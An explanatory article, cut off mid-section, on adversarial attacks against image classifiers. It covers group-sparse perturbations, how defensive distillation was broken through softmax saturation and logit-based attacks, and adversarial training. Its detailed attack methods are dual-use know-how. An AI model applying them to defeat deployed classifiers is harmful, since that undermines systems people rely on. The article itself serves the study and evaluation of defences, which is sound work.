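# Defensive distillation and adversarial training against structured group attacks on image classifiers

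## What a group attack is and what it means to resist one

An image classifier is a program that gives each image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "the digit 7". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and small, deliberate changes to an image's pixels, often invisible to a viewer, can make them give a wrong label. Two training methods aim to prevent this. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first one. Adversarial training trains a network on altered images paired with their correct labels. One test of both methods is a structured group attack, which changes only a few blocks of neighbouring pixels. Whether a defence resists the attack depends on how much the attacker may change the image and how that change is measured.

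### From pixels to a label

To a network, a greyscale image is a list of numbers, one per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel. The network puts these numbers through layers of arithmetic, and the last layer produces one score for each class. These scores are the logits. A function called the softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities p, which are all positive and add up to 1:

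pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability, which is always the one with the largest logit. So an attacker only has to raise one wrong logit above the right one, which here means closing a gap of 1.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier give a wrong label. The change is called the perturbation, written δ, and the adversarial example is the original image x plus δ. The perturbation can be very small. In one extreme case, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) fooled Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

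Attackers usually find such perturbations with the same calculus that trains the network. Training works with a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The training program calculates how the loss responds to each of the network's weights and shifts the weights to bring it down. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the loss responds to each pixel. The result is a gradient with one entry per pixel value, and from the sign of each entry the attacker can read whether to brighten or darken that pixel. The fast gradient sign method, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe among other attacks, moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the harmful direction:

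x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the loss and y is the correct label. Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the loss. Suppose an image has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in all, and the loss changes at a rate of 0.05 per unit of brightness at every pixel. Changing one pixel by 0.02 raises the loss by 0.001. Changing every pixel by that amount, each in the direction that increases the loss, raises it by about 0.78. This estimate is accurate only close to the original image because a network is not linear. Stronger attacks therefore take many smaller steps, recalculate the gradient after each one, and move the image back into the permitted range whenever a step takes it outside.

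### Measuring the change

The fast gradient sign method spreads its changes evenly over the whole image, whereas a group attack concentrates them in a few places. How the two compare in size depends heavily on the norm used to measure them. For example, in a greyscale image of 4 by 4 pixels, changing one 2 by 2 block by 0.25 per pixel gives the same L2 norm as changing all 16 pixels by 0.125, but twice the L∞ norm.

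- The l0 norm counts the values that changed, so it is 4.
- The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 4 × 0.25 = 1.
- The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares: √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5.
- The l-infinity norm is the largest single change, 0.25.

In colour the same block holds twelve numbers, and its l0 norm is either 4 or 12 depending on the convention. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour channels has changed. In other attacks, each channel counts separately. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) call these conventions pixel-wise and element-wise sparsity in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*. The l0 figures in two papers are directly comparable only if both use the same convention.

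A limit on one of these norms still leaves the attacker free in other ways. An l-infinity limit allows changes to every pixel as long as each change is small, while an l0 limit allows only a few pixels to change but lets each of them go from black to white. None of the four norms depends on where the changed pixels are, so every value in the list would stay the same if the four altered pixels in the example were far apart instead of side by side.

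A group is a block of neighbouring pixels, with all their colour channels, treated as a single unit. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the group-sparse attack StrAttack, forms groups by sliding a square mask across the image. On a 4 by 4 image, a 2 by 2 mask that moves two pixels at a time marks out four separate groups. If the mask moves one pixel at a time, it marks out nine overlapping groups.

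A perturbation is group-sparse when it is zero on most groups and concentrated in a few. The idea comes from statistics, where researchers used it to select whole sets of related factors in a regression. Two measures of group sparsity are common. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) counts the groups that contain any change. Xu and colleagues add up the l2 lengths of the perturbation within each group. The count is awkward to minimise with gradients because even the smallest change to an untouched group raises it by 1. The sum grows continuously, so an attacker can add it as a penalty to the attack's objective.

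The table shows both measures for four perturbations of the 4 by 4 image, using the four separate groups. All four perturbations have the same l2 norm.

| Perturbation | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity | Groups changed | Sum of group lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 2 by 2 block, 0.25 per pixel | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Four pixels in four different groups, 0.25 each | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
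| All sixteen pixels, 0.125 each | 16 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 4 | 1 |
| One pixel, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first two rows have the same values for all four norms and differ only on the group measures. But the single strongly altered pixel in the last row scores exactly as well on the group measures as a whole block does, so a group penalty alone gives the attacker no reason to fill the block. That requires something else, such as a limit on the largest single change. An l-infinity limit of 0.25 rules out the one-pixel perturbation but allows the block.

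"Group attack" can also mean adding one perturbation to many images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) sets two conditions for such a perturbation. Its norm must stay below a limit, and adding it must change the classifier's label on at least a chosen share of natural images. The perturbation may well cover every pixel of each image, so it need not be group-sparse. The fooling ratio measures its success as the share of images whose label changes. This differs slightly from an error rate because it includes images that the classifier had wrong from the start.

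### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a description of the attacker it is meant to resist. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend that every defence come with a threat model that states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if it must produce a particular wrong label. Turning a 4 into a 9 is usually easier than turning it into a 0, so targeted results depend on how the target is chosen. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for a randomly chosen target, the easiest target and the hardest target, and Xu and colleagues do the same. Although an untargeted attack is easier in principle, Carlini and colleagues note that running a targeted attack on each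 wrong class in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted run.

A white-box attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, and can calculate gradients directly. Black-box attackers lack this access, though some can send in images and see the network's answers. Others cannot, so they rely on transfer, which means building adversarial examples on a network of their own and hoping that these also fool the target. They often do, although Kurakin and colleagues put the share that transfers at anywhere from a few percent to almost all, depending on the networks and the data. Transfer attacks are also useful to testers because they don't use the defended network's gradients, so they can expose a defence that has only made those gradients less useful to an attacker without correcting the network's errors.

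Researchers usually judge a defence by assuming that the attacker has white-box access. Carlini and colleagues borrow this assumption from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle states that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A network that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse is not always true.

In this field, an attacker's capabilities are nearly always defined by a budget, which is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, written ε and measured in a stated norm. The norm matters as much as the number. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to withstand perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 1.5. Defeating it with perturbations limited in l-infinity instead may be a useful finding, since it suggests that the defence has limited practical value, but it "is not a break of the defense",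 because the claim did not cover l-infinity.

The gap between the two situations can be very wide. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested 20 defended networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One of them, trained to withstand l-infinity perturbations, still classified about 67% of the images correctly when attackers could change every value by up to 8/255. When the limit was an l1 norm of 12, the figure was about 8%. Yet an l1 norm of 12 is the smaller amount in total. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and moving each of them by 8/255 adds up to an l1 norm of about 96. What the l1 attacker gains is permission to spend the change in a few places, and a group attacker wants the same permission. (An l1 attack does not have to choose neighbouring pixels, so the result is suggestive for group attacks and no more than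 that.)

### Two ways to score an attack

Researchers report attacks in two ways, and the same phrase, "100% success", turns up in both with different meanings.

In a fixed-budget test, the attacker looks for the most damaging perturbation within a set limit. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. For an untargeted attack, it is easy to convert between the two. If a network classifies 90% of unaltered images correctly and the attack succeeds on 40% of those, robust accuracy is 54%. Some papers also count images that the network misclassified before the attack, which raises the success rate.

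A minimum-distortion test sets no limit on the size of the perturbation. For each image, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label and reports its size. The success rate should always be 100%, because an attacker with no limit could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. In l-infinity, a change of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into a uniform grey square, and no classifier can do better than guess on those. Carlini and colleagues treat a success rate below 100% as a sign that someone has applied the attack incorrectly, and they advise reporting the mean or median perturbation size instead of the success rate.

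Suppose the smallest successful perturbations for five images have l-infinity norms of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.20, and a defence doubles each one. A minimum-distortion attack still succeeds on all five images, but the median perturbation size rises from 0.08 to 0.16. At a fixed budget of 0.1, the success rate falls from 60% to 40%. At a budget of 0.03, it falls from 20% to 0%, and someone who saw only this result might think the defence had solved the problem.

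A 100% success rate at a fixed perturbation budget means that the defence protected none of the attacked images within that limit. In a minimum-distortion test, the same rate is informative about the defence only if one knows how large the perturbations had to be. Xu and colleagues report both kinds of result in their work on StrAttack, and readers who confuse them will misjudge how well the two defences performed.

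A single set of measurements can provide both. Given the smallest successful perturbation for each image, one can count the images for which it exceeds ε. Repeating this for every ε gives a curve of robust accuracy against budget, and a fixed-budget test gives one point on that curve. Scionis and colleagues base their evaluation on such curves. As in all testing by attack, the measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, because a better attack might find a smaller perturbation that works.

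*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that some papers on new attacks report success at a fixed budget and others report the median perturbation size, often on different networks and data, which makes their results hard to compare. Even with one score and one norm, the choice of budget can change the ranking of the defences. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved five or more places in the ranking.

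## Defensive distillation, 2015 to 2017: how it works and how it was broken

Most attacks on image classifiers begin by calculating how strongly the network's output responds to each pixel. Defensive distillation tries to make this response so weak that the attack has little information to use. It changes how the network is trained, but not its architecture, and uses no adversarial examples. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed the method and reported that one attack's success rate on handwritten digits fell from 95.89% to 0.45%. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner fooled networks of the same design on every image they tried.

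### Learning from another network's probabilities

Distillation began as a way to shrink networks. A large network labels the training images with its output probabilities, and a smaller network learns from those labels instead of the original ones. Probabilities carry more information than a single class label. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", so the second network learns that this image looks a lot like a 1. Papernot and colleagues kept the two networks the same size because they wanted robustness, not compression.

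The method relies on a softmax with an extra setting, the temperature T, which divides every logit:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₘ/T))

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, and about 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 at T = 20. A higher temperature pushes all the probabilities towards 1/m, where m is the number of classes, but never changes their order, so the label stays the same.

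Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the images and their ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as T = 20.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at T = 20, and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the same images, with the recorded probabilities as labels, again at T = 20.
4. Discard the teacher and use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

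The defender pays for one additional training run. At test time the distilled network is as fast as an ordinary one.

### Why a high temperature was supposed to help

Papernot and colleagues measured sensitivity by the rate at which each output probability changes with each pixel value xⱼ. Differentiating the softmax gives, in a slightly tidied form:

∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = (pᵢ/T) · Σₗ pₗ (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

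Their argument depends on the T in the denominator. For fixed logits, a higher temperature makes all these rates smaller, so an attacker has to change the image more to get the same effect. The obvious difficulty is that the last step of the procedure sets T back to 1. They answered that the weights do not change at that step, so the low sensitivity acquired in training should persist. They presented this as an intuition that matched their experiments but still needed formal analysis.

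They also argued that training on the teacher's probabilities penalises overconfidence and should give a smoother function between the training images. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1 and all others towards 0, even for an image with features of two classes. Their own derivation limits this argument, because the second network's loss is lowest when it matches the teacher's probabilities exactly. A perfect training run would therefore reproduce the teacher's outputs, and any gain in robustness over the teacher has to come from imperfect training. They turned to experiments to show that there was such a gain.

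### The original evidence

The attack in those experiments was the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which the same group had introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). It is a targeted attack designed to keep the l0 norm of the perturbation small. At each step it considers pairs of pixel values and estimates α, the effect of raising both values on the target class, and β, the combined effect on all the other classes. It picks the pair with the largest −αβ among those with positive α and negative β, sets both values to a fixed high level and repeats. It stops when the network outputs the target class or when it has changed 112 values, which is 14% of a digit image. The two pixels of a pair can be anywhere in the image, so the result is sparse but not group-sparse.

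Papernot and colleagues trained nine-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to get each image misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes, making 900 attempts per network. The table gives the percentage that succeeded.

| Temperature in training | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
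| No distillation | 87.89 | 95.89 |
| 1 | 92.78 | 91 |
| 2 | 87.67 | 82.23 |
| 5 | 67 | 24.67 |
| 10 | 47.56 | 6.78 |
| 20 | 18.23 | 1.34 |
| 40 | 9.34 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 5.11 | 0.45 |

(For CIFAR-10 at T = 20, the paper's text gives slightly different figures, a fall from 89.9% to 16.76%.) At the highest temperature, about four of the 900 attempts on digits still worked. Distillation had little effect on accuracy. At T = 20, the digit network classified 99.05% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 99.51% without distillation, and the CIFAR-10 network improved from 80.95% to 81.39%.

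In the row for T = 1, the second network learns from the teacher's probabilities at an ordinary temperature, and the attack works nearly as well as before on MNIST and slightly better on CIFAR-10. Almost the whole effect therefore comes from the temperature. This result does not support the argument about labels, but it does not quite refute it, because a teacher trained at T = 1 is so confident that its probabilities add little to the original labels.

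They also estimated robustness as the smallest share of input values that an attacker has to change, averaged over the test set. The estimate rose from 1.55% to 13.79% on MNIST at T = 20, and from 0.39% to 2.56% on CIFAR-10 at T = 50. These figures also came from JSMA, so they are only upper bounds. The MNIST figure is close to the 14% at which JSMA stops, which suggests that it mostly reflects attempts that reached that cutoff.

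*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) added a test with the fast gradient sign method on all 10,000 MNIST test images. With an l-infinity budget of 0.3, the attack succeeded on 88.03% of images against an undistilled network and on fewer than 1.5% against one distilled at T = 100.

The defence had stopped two kinds of attack, one that changes a few pixels a lot and one that changes all of them a little. But in both tests the attacker used an existing method without adapting it to the defence. Papernot and colleagues had considered an attacker who knew about distillation and wrote that it was "not clear how he could exploit this".

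### How the softmax saturates

The formula shows sensitivity falling with T only if the logits stay the same, but training changes them. The training loss depends on the logits divided by T, so a network trained at T = 20 can fit its labels as well as an ordinary network by producing logits 20 times as large. These logits also respond 20 times as strongly to each pixel, which cancels the 1/T in the formula. When the temperature returns to 1, the larger logits are no longer scaled down.

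Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, checked this on MNIST. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an undistilled network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

To see how this affects an attack, consider only the correct class and one wrong class. Suppose that, after division by T = 20, the correct class's logit is 5 higher, and that moving the image in some direction closes this gap at a rate of 10 per unit of distance. At test time the network uses the undivided logits, which differ by 100.

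| | Logits divided by 20, as in training | Undivided logits, as at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two logits | 5 | 100 |
| Probability of the wrong class | 0.0067 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Initial rise of that probability per unit of distance | 0.066 | 7 × 10⁻⁴² |
| Rate at which the gap closes | 10 | 200 |
| Distance at which the label changes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The wrong class gets a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰ at test time. Computers usually run neural networks with 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and round 1 − 10⁻⁴⁴ to 1, so the computer stores the probability of the correct class as exactly 1. In this two-class case, the slope of that probability is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is computed as exactly 0. At T = 100 the gap would be 500 and the wrong class's probability about 10⁻²¹⁷, which is too small for a 32-bit number to represent. An attack that follows the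 slope of the probabilities then gets no information about which pixels to change. The last row of the table is unchanged, because the label changes where the two logits are equal, and multiplying both by 20 does not shift that point.

Papernot and McDaniel later called this gradient masking, meaning that a defence destroys the gradients an attack needs without reducing the network's errors.

The original experiments already contained signs of saturation. Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation shrank the gradients by a factor of more than 10³⁰. On CIFAR-10 at T = 100, the mean gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. They ran these calculations in 32-bit arithmetic, where values of that size are barely distinguishable from zero, and interpreted the result as evidence of a smoother network. At T = 20, they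 reported an accuracy of 81.39% and an average confidence in the correct class of 81.06%, counting each misclassified image as zero. Dividing the confidence by the accuracy gives an average confidence of about 99.6% on the images that the network classified correctly. A small gradient at such an image means that the surface is flat there, but robustness depends on how far the flat region extends.

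### Repairing the old attack

An attacker can correct for the oversized logits by dividing them by T again. Carlini and Wagner made this the main change in their first paper, where they set out to repair JSMA. They calculated gradients from the softmax of z/T so that the gradients didn't vanish. They also replaced the product −αβ with the difference α − β and chose one pixel at a time instead of a pair. Since the probabilities add up to 1, this rule picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

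On MNIST networks distilled at T = 100, the strongest setting in the original work, the repaired attack reached its target on 96.4% of images. It changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image, whereas the original evaluation had allowed 112. The same attack on an undistilled network succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner noted that they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, so the difference doesn't show that distillation makes a network weaker. But distillation's protection against JSMA disappeared after a few small changes to the attack.

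JSMA exists in two versions. The original uses the gradients of the logits, which do not vanish. For the tests on distilled networks, its inventors had switched to the vanishing gradients of the softmax output. But the logit version also fails on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to JSMA treating all logits as equally important. It may reject a pixel that helps the target class because the same pixel also raises the logit of a class with no chance of being predicted, and larger logits make such irrelevant changes larger. This cannot be the full explanation, because if distillation multiplied every logit by exactly T, it would also multiply every α and β by T and leave the ranking of the pixel pairs unchanged. The logits must also have changed relative to one another.

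### An attack built on logit differences

In their second and longer paper, Carlini and Wagner designed new attacks from the beginning. They look for a perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second, f, is a loss that should be positive as long as the attack has failed, and the constant c sets the balance between the two. The version of f that they settled on for a target class t is:

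f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ )

The loss takes the largest logit among the non-target classes and subtracts the target's logit. With κ = 0, it reaches zero when the two logits are equal, and after that the attack only reduces the size of the perturbation. With a positive κ, the attack keeps lowering the loss until the target's logit is larger by κ.

This loss does not use the softmax, so saturation cannot affect it. If distillation multiplies all logits by 20 and κ = 0, the loss at every image is also multiplied by 20. It still reaches zero at the same images, and its slope is 20 times steeper instead of 40 orders of magnitude flatter. Dividing c by 20 restores the original problem, with the same best perturbation. The attacker does not need to know T, because the attack already searches for a suitable c. In the tests that compared different losses, this search used 20 rounds of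 binary search.

The choice of loss mattered on ordinary networks too. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on an undistilled MNIST network. With either of the two losses built on logits, the attack always reached a randomly chosen target class. With three of the five built on the softmax output, it succeeded on only 44% to 55% of images when it used its standard way of keeping pixels in range. A milder form of the same saturation caused these failures. For one such loss, the gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. If c, the weight on the loss, is large enough to start the search, it is about a million times too large by the end, and the search overshoots.

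The l2 attack minimises this objective directly. The l0 attack starts with every pixel free to change, runs the l2 attack, freezes a pixel that contributed little, and repeats until the l2 attack fails. The l-infinity attack penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth each time it succeeds. Penalising only the largest change works badly because the search keeps shifting the largest change from one pixel to another.

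All three attacks succeeded on 100% of images against networks distilled at T = 100. These were minimum-distortion tests, so the sizes of the perturbations matter more than the success rate. The table gives the average sizes for randomly chosen targets.

| Norm | MNIST, undistilled | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undistilled | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
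| l2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| l-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added "almost no value". That is fair for MNIST but a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the l2 and l-infinity perturbations had to be nearly twice as large, though they were still tiny. An l-infinity change of 0.023 is about 6 of the 255 brightness steps between black and white.

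Supporters of defensive distillation had claimed that it resisted attacks that change up to 112 values and l-infinity changes of up to 0.3. The new attacks succeeded with perturbations well within those limits. On distilled digit networks, they needed an average of 19 changed pixels or an average l-infinity change of 0.18. Even for the hardest target class, the averages were 36 pixels and 0.25.

If a higher temperature made a network more robust, fooling it should take larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the average l2 size of the perturbations. When they ran JSMA on distilled networks over the same temperature range, its success rate dropped quickly as the temperature rose, as in the original study. The original measurements were therefore reproducible, but they reflected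 JSMA's weakness as an attack.

### Attacking without the defended network's gradients

Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence by transferring adversarial examples built on an undistilled MNIST network to a distilled one. An example that barely crosses the first network's decision boundary may well not fool the second, so they used κ to make examples that the first network misclassified by a wide margin. Nearly all examples transferred between two undistilled networks once κ reached about 20, and to a network distilled at T = 100 once κ reached 40. A larger κ generally requires a larger perturbation, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder but did not prevent it. Carlini and Wagner recommended this transfer test for any new defence, including one that blocks gradients completely.

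They left one observation unexplained. The fast gradient sign method at first fails on distilled networks because the gradients are zero, as expected. But it still failed after they divided the logits by T, which had helped make JSMA work again. If distillation only rescaled the logits, dividing by T would restore an ordinary network, and the attack should work about as well as usual. So distilled networks must also differ in some other way that hampers a single large step. Together with the larger perturbations on CIFAR-10, this suggests that distillation has some real effect on the network, though one far too small to stop an attacker who takes many steps.

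### The replies of 2017

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) conceded that attackers could evade their original method, either by transferring adversarial examples from an undefended network or by using optimisation attacks like Carlini and Wagner's. They attributed the success of the optimisation attacks to gradient masking. In their new version, both networks train and run at T = 1 rather than at a raised temperature, and the first passes a measure of uncertainty to the second.

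To obtain it, they run the first network 20 times on each training image and switch off a random selection of its neurons each time. If the logits vary a lot between runs, the network is unsure about the image. The second network has an additional output, an outlier class, for inputs that it should reject. The label of each training image divides the probability between the correct class and the outlier class:

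- outlier class: α · σ(x)/σₘₐₓ
- correct class: 1 − α · σ(x)/σₘₐₓ

Here σ(x) is the variance of the logits for that image, σₘₐₓ is the highest variance in the training set, and α is a weight set to 0.9. An image with half the highest variance gets 0.45 for "outlier" and 0.55 for its correct class. The most uncertain image gets 0.9 for "outlier", so the network learns to reject it. Another term in the training loss deals with very small perturbations by acting on the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes.

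The evaluation on MNIST counted an attack as defeated if the network either gave the right label or rejected the image. Without the defence, the three attacks caused errors on 90.8% to 96.0% of images. With it, the network correctly labelled or rejected a large share of the gradient-method and JSMA examples with perturbations up to an l2 norm of about 4. Perturbations with a norm above 5 began to alter the digit itself. The optimisation attack still had what Papernot and McDaniel called an "evasion window", for κ between 2 and 2.5. On unaltered images, the defence lowered accuracy from 98.41% to 97.28%, and the defended network rejected fewer than 1% of them.

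Examples transferred from other networks did about as well as direct attacks. Papernot and McDaniel took this as a sign that the new version does not mask gradients. That is reasonable, because a network that masks gradients should appear to resist direct attacks much better than transferred ones. They called their evaluation preliminary. It covers one easy dataset and no attacks adapted to the outlier class, and the original defence had also looked good in a test like this.

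Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*, took up a different possible refuge for the defence. Carlini and Wagner's loss needs the logits, and many online services return only probabilities. But the logits are not well hidden. The softmax divides every exponential by the same sum, which cancels when one subtracts two logarithms:

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

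An attacker can therefore replace each logit in the loss with the logarithm of a probability and get the same value. With a distilled network, however, the computer can round a probability to 0, which makes its logarithm minus infinity and the loss useless. Liu and colleagues added a tiny constant to every probability. They also added random noise to the image at every step, so that the search covers a region around the image instead of a single point. At T = 5, the noise raised the success rate from about 20% to 86.6%.

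At T = 100, the attack on its own had a success rate of only 26.6% in their table and about 35% in their text. They got around this by building the examples on a network distilled at T = 5 and transferring them to the one distilled at T = 100, where 78.8% worked. They admitted that the attack is not strictly black-box, because it requires access to a second network with a low temperature. Their method also minimises the loss with a gradient-based optimiser, and they describe no way to estimate the gradients from the network's answers. It is safer to conclude that the attack works without logits than that an outsider could carry it out with queries alone.

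The same paper also reports a fixed-budget test with full access to the network. On an undistilled CIFAR-10 network, Liu and colleagues reached their target for every image when they could change each value by 7 of 255 brightness steps. For distilled networks they needed about 10 steps, over a wide range of temperatures. Like Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 figures, this suggests a small but real gain that hardly depends on temperature.

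### The defence since then

Distilled networks remained a common test case, including for StrAttack in 2018. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) noted that defensive distillation can count as an example of gradient masking, and gave it a separate entry only because it was popular.

Recent surveys differ in how critically they treat defensive distillation. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists it among current defences and describes the gain as remarkable. It repeats the original figures of a fall in attack success from 95% to under 0.5% and a reduction in gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, which are correct for the 2015 form of JSMA but not for stronger attacks. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of systems that learn by trial and error, cites Carlini and Wagner's result and concludes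 that distillation needs support from other measures, such as adversarial training and the detection of altered inputs. It adds that the defence may be vulnerable to attacks that do not use gradients. This understates the problem, because Carlini and Wagner's attacks use gradients at every step and differ from earlier ones only in what they take the gradient of.

Direct retests are rare. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 46 defence papers whose code they could still run, to test whether language models can break such defences unaided. The list includes the original distillation paper, but the published results give no score under its name. The researchers name gradient masking, which was distillation's main flaw, and related ways of obscuring gradients as the most frequent reason for false claims of robustness.

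Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, report that classifiers trained at raised temperatures, without a teacher, better resist ordinary image corruption and untargeted projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small gradient steps within a budget. They also see potential for higher temperatures in adversarial training. The resistance to image corruption cannot be an effect of gradient masking, because corruption uses no gradients. The resistance to projected gradient descent is weaker evidence of robustness. If a network trains at a high temperature and then runs at T = 1, its softmax can saturate as it did in 2015, which makes an attack on the usual loss look weaker than it should. An attack on logit differences, or a transfer test with high-confidence examples, would help distinguish real robustness from masking.

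## Adversarial training, from 2014: how it works and what it protects against

Adversarial training targets a network's errors directly by training it on altered images with their correct labels. Defensive distillation left most of those errors in place and hid the gradients that lead to them. The four main forms of adversarial training protect against very different attackers, and later tests of group attacks do not all use the same form, so a result against "adversarial training" is hard to interpret without knowing which one the testers used.

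| Form | Network the examples are meant to fool | When the defender makes them |
|---|---|---|
| One-step training | The network in training | At every training step, from one gradient |
| Retraining on stored examples | The original, undefended network | Once, before retraining |
| Ensemble adversarial training | The network in training and several fixed ones | At every step, or partly in advance |
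| Min-max training | The network in training | At every training step, from many gradients |

### Training on one-step examples

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method partly to make adversarial training affordable. Earlier researchers had needed a slow optimisation for each example. With the new method one gradient is enough, so a program can make fresh examples at every training step. The training loss is a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the loss on the altered image:

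J̃(x, y) = α · J(x, y) + (1 − α) · J(x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)), y)

Goodfellow and colleagues set α to 0.5 and didn't tune it.

A linear classifier shows what this does. Suppose it labels an image +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x + b. Multiplying that score by the correct label y gives the margin, which is positive when the answer is right. The worst perturbation within an l-infinity budget of ε moves each pixel by ε against the correct label and lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training on the worst case therefore means minimising

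log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

The loss falls if the total magnitude of the weights shrinks or the margin grows. Random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation has much less effect because its positive and negative changes cancel out on average.

The experiments fit this account. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, a network without adversarial training misclassified 89.4% of fast-gradient-sign examples, and an adversarially trained one misclassified 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise. Adversarial training also helped a little on unaltered digits, where the error of a large network fell from 1.14% to about 0.78%. Examples built on the undefended network fooled the defended one on 19.6% of images, slightly more than the 17.9% for examples built on the defended network itself. That result looks less reassuring in hindsight,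 because an attacker with full access to the defended network should do better than one without it.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each training batch with adversarial versions and gave those a weight of 0.3 in the loss. They also drew a new perturbation size ε for each image, up to 16 of 255 brightness steps, because networks trained at one fixed ε resisted only perturbations of that size.

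### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested an ImageNet network with the fast gradient sign method. The network correctly classified 88.7% of the images that the attack had changed by 8/255, but only 76.6% of unaltered images.

The attack's formula contains the correct label y, so a single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way that depends on y, and the network can learn to infer y from the change. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. They counted a label as leaked if the network correctly classified an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassified one made from the same image without it. The 2014 MNIST network also leaked labels, but only 79 out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3, too few for anyone to have noticed.

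The remedy is to keep the true label out of the attack. Kurakin and colleagues took one step towards the class that the network considered least likely:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y_LL))

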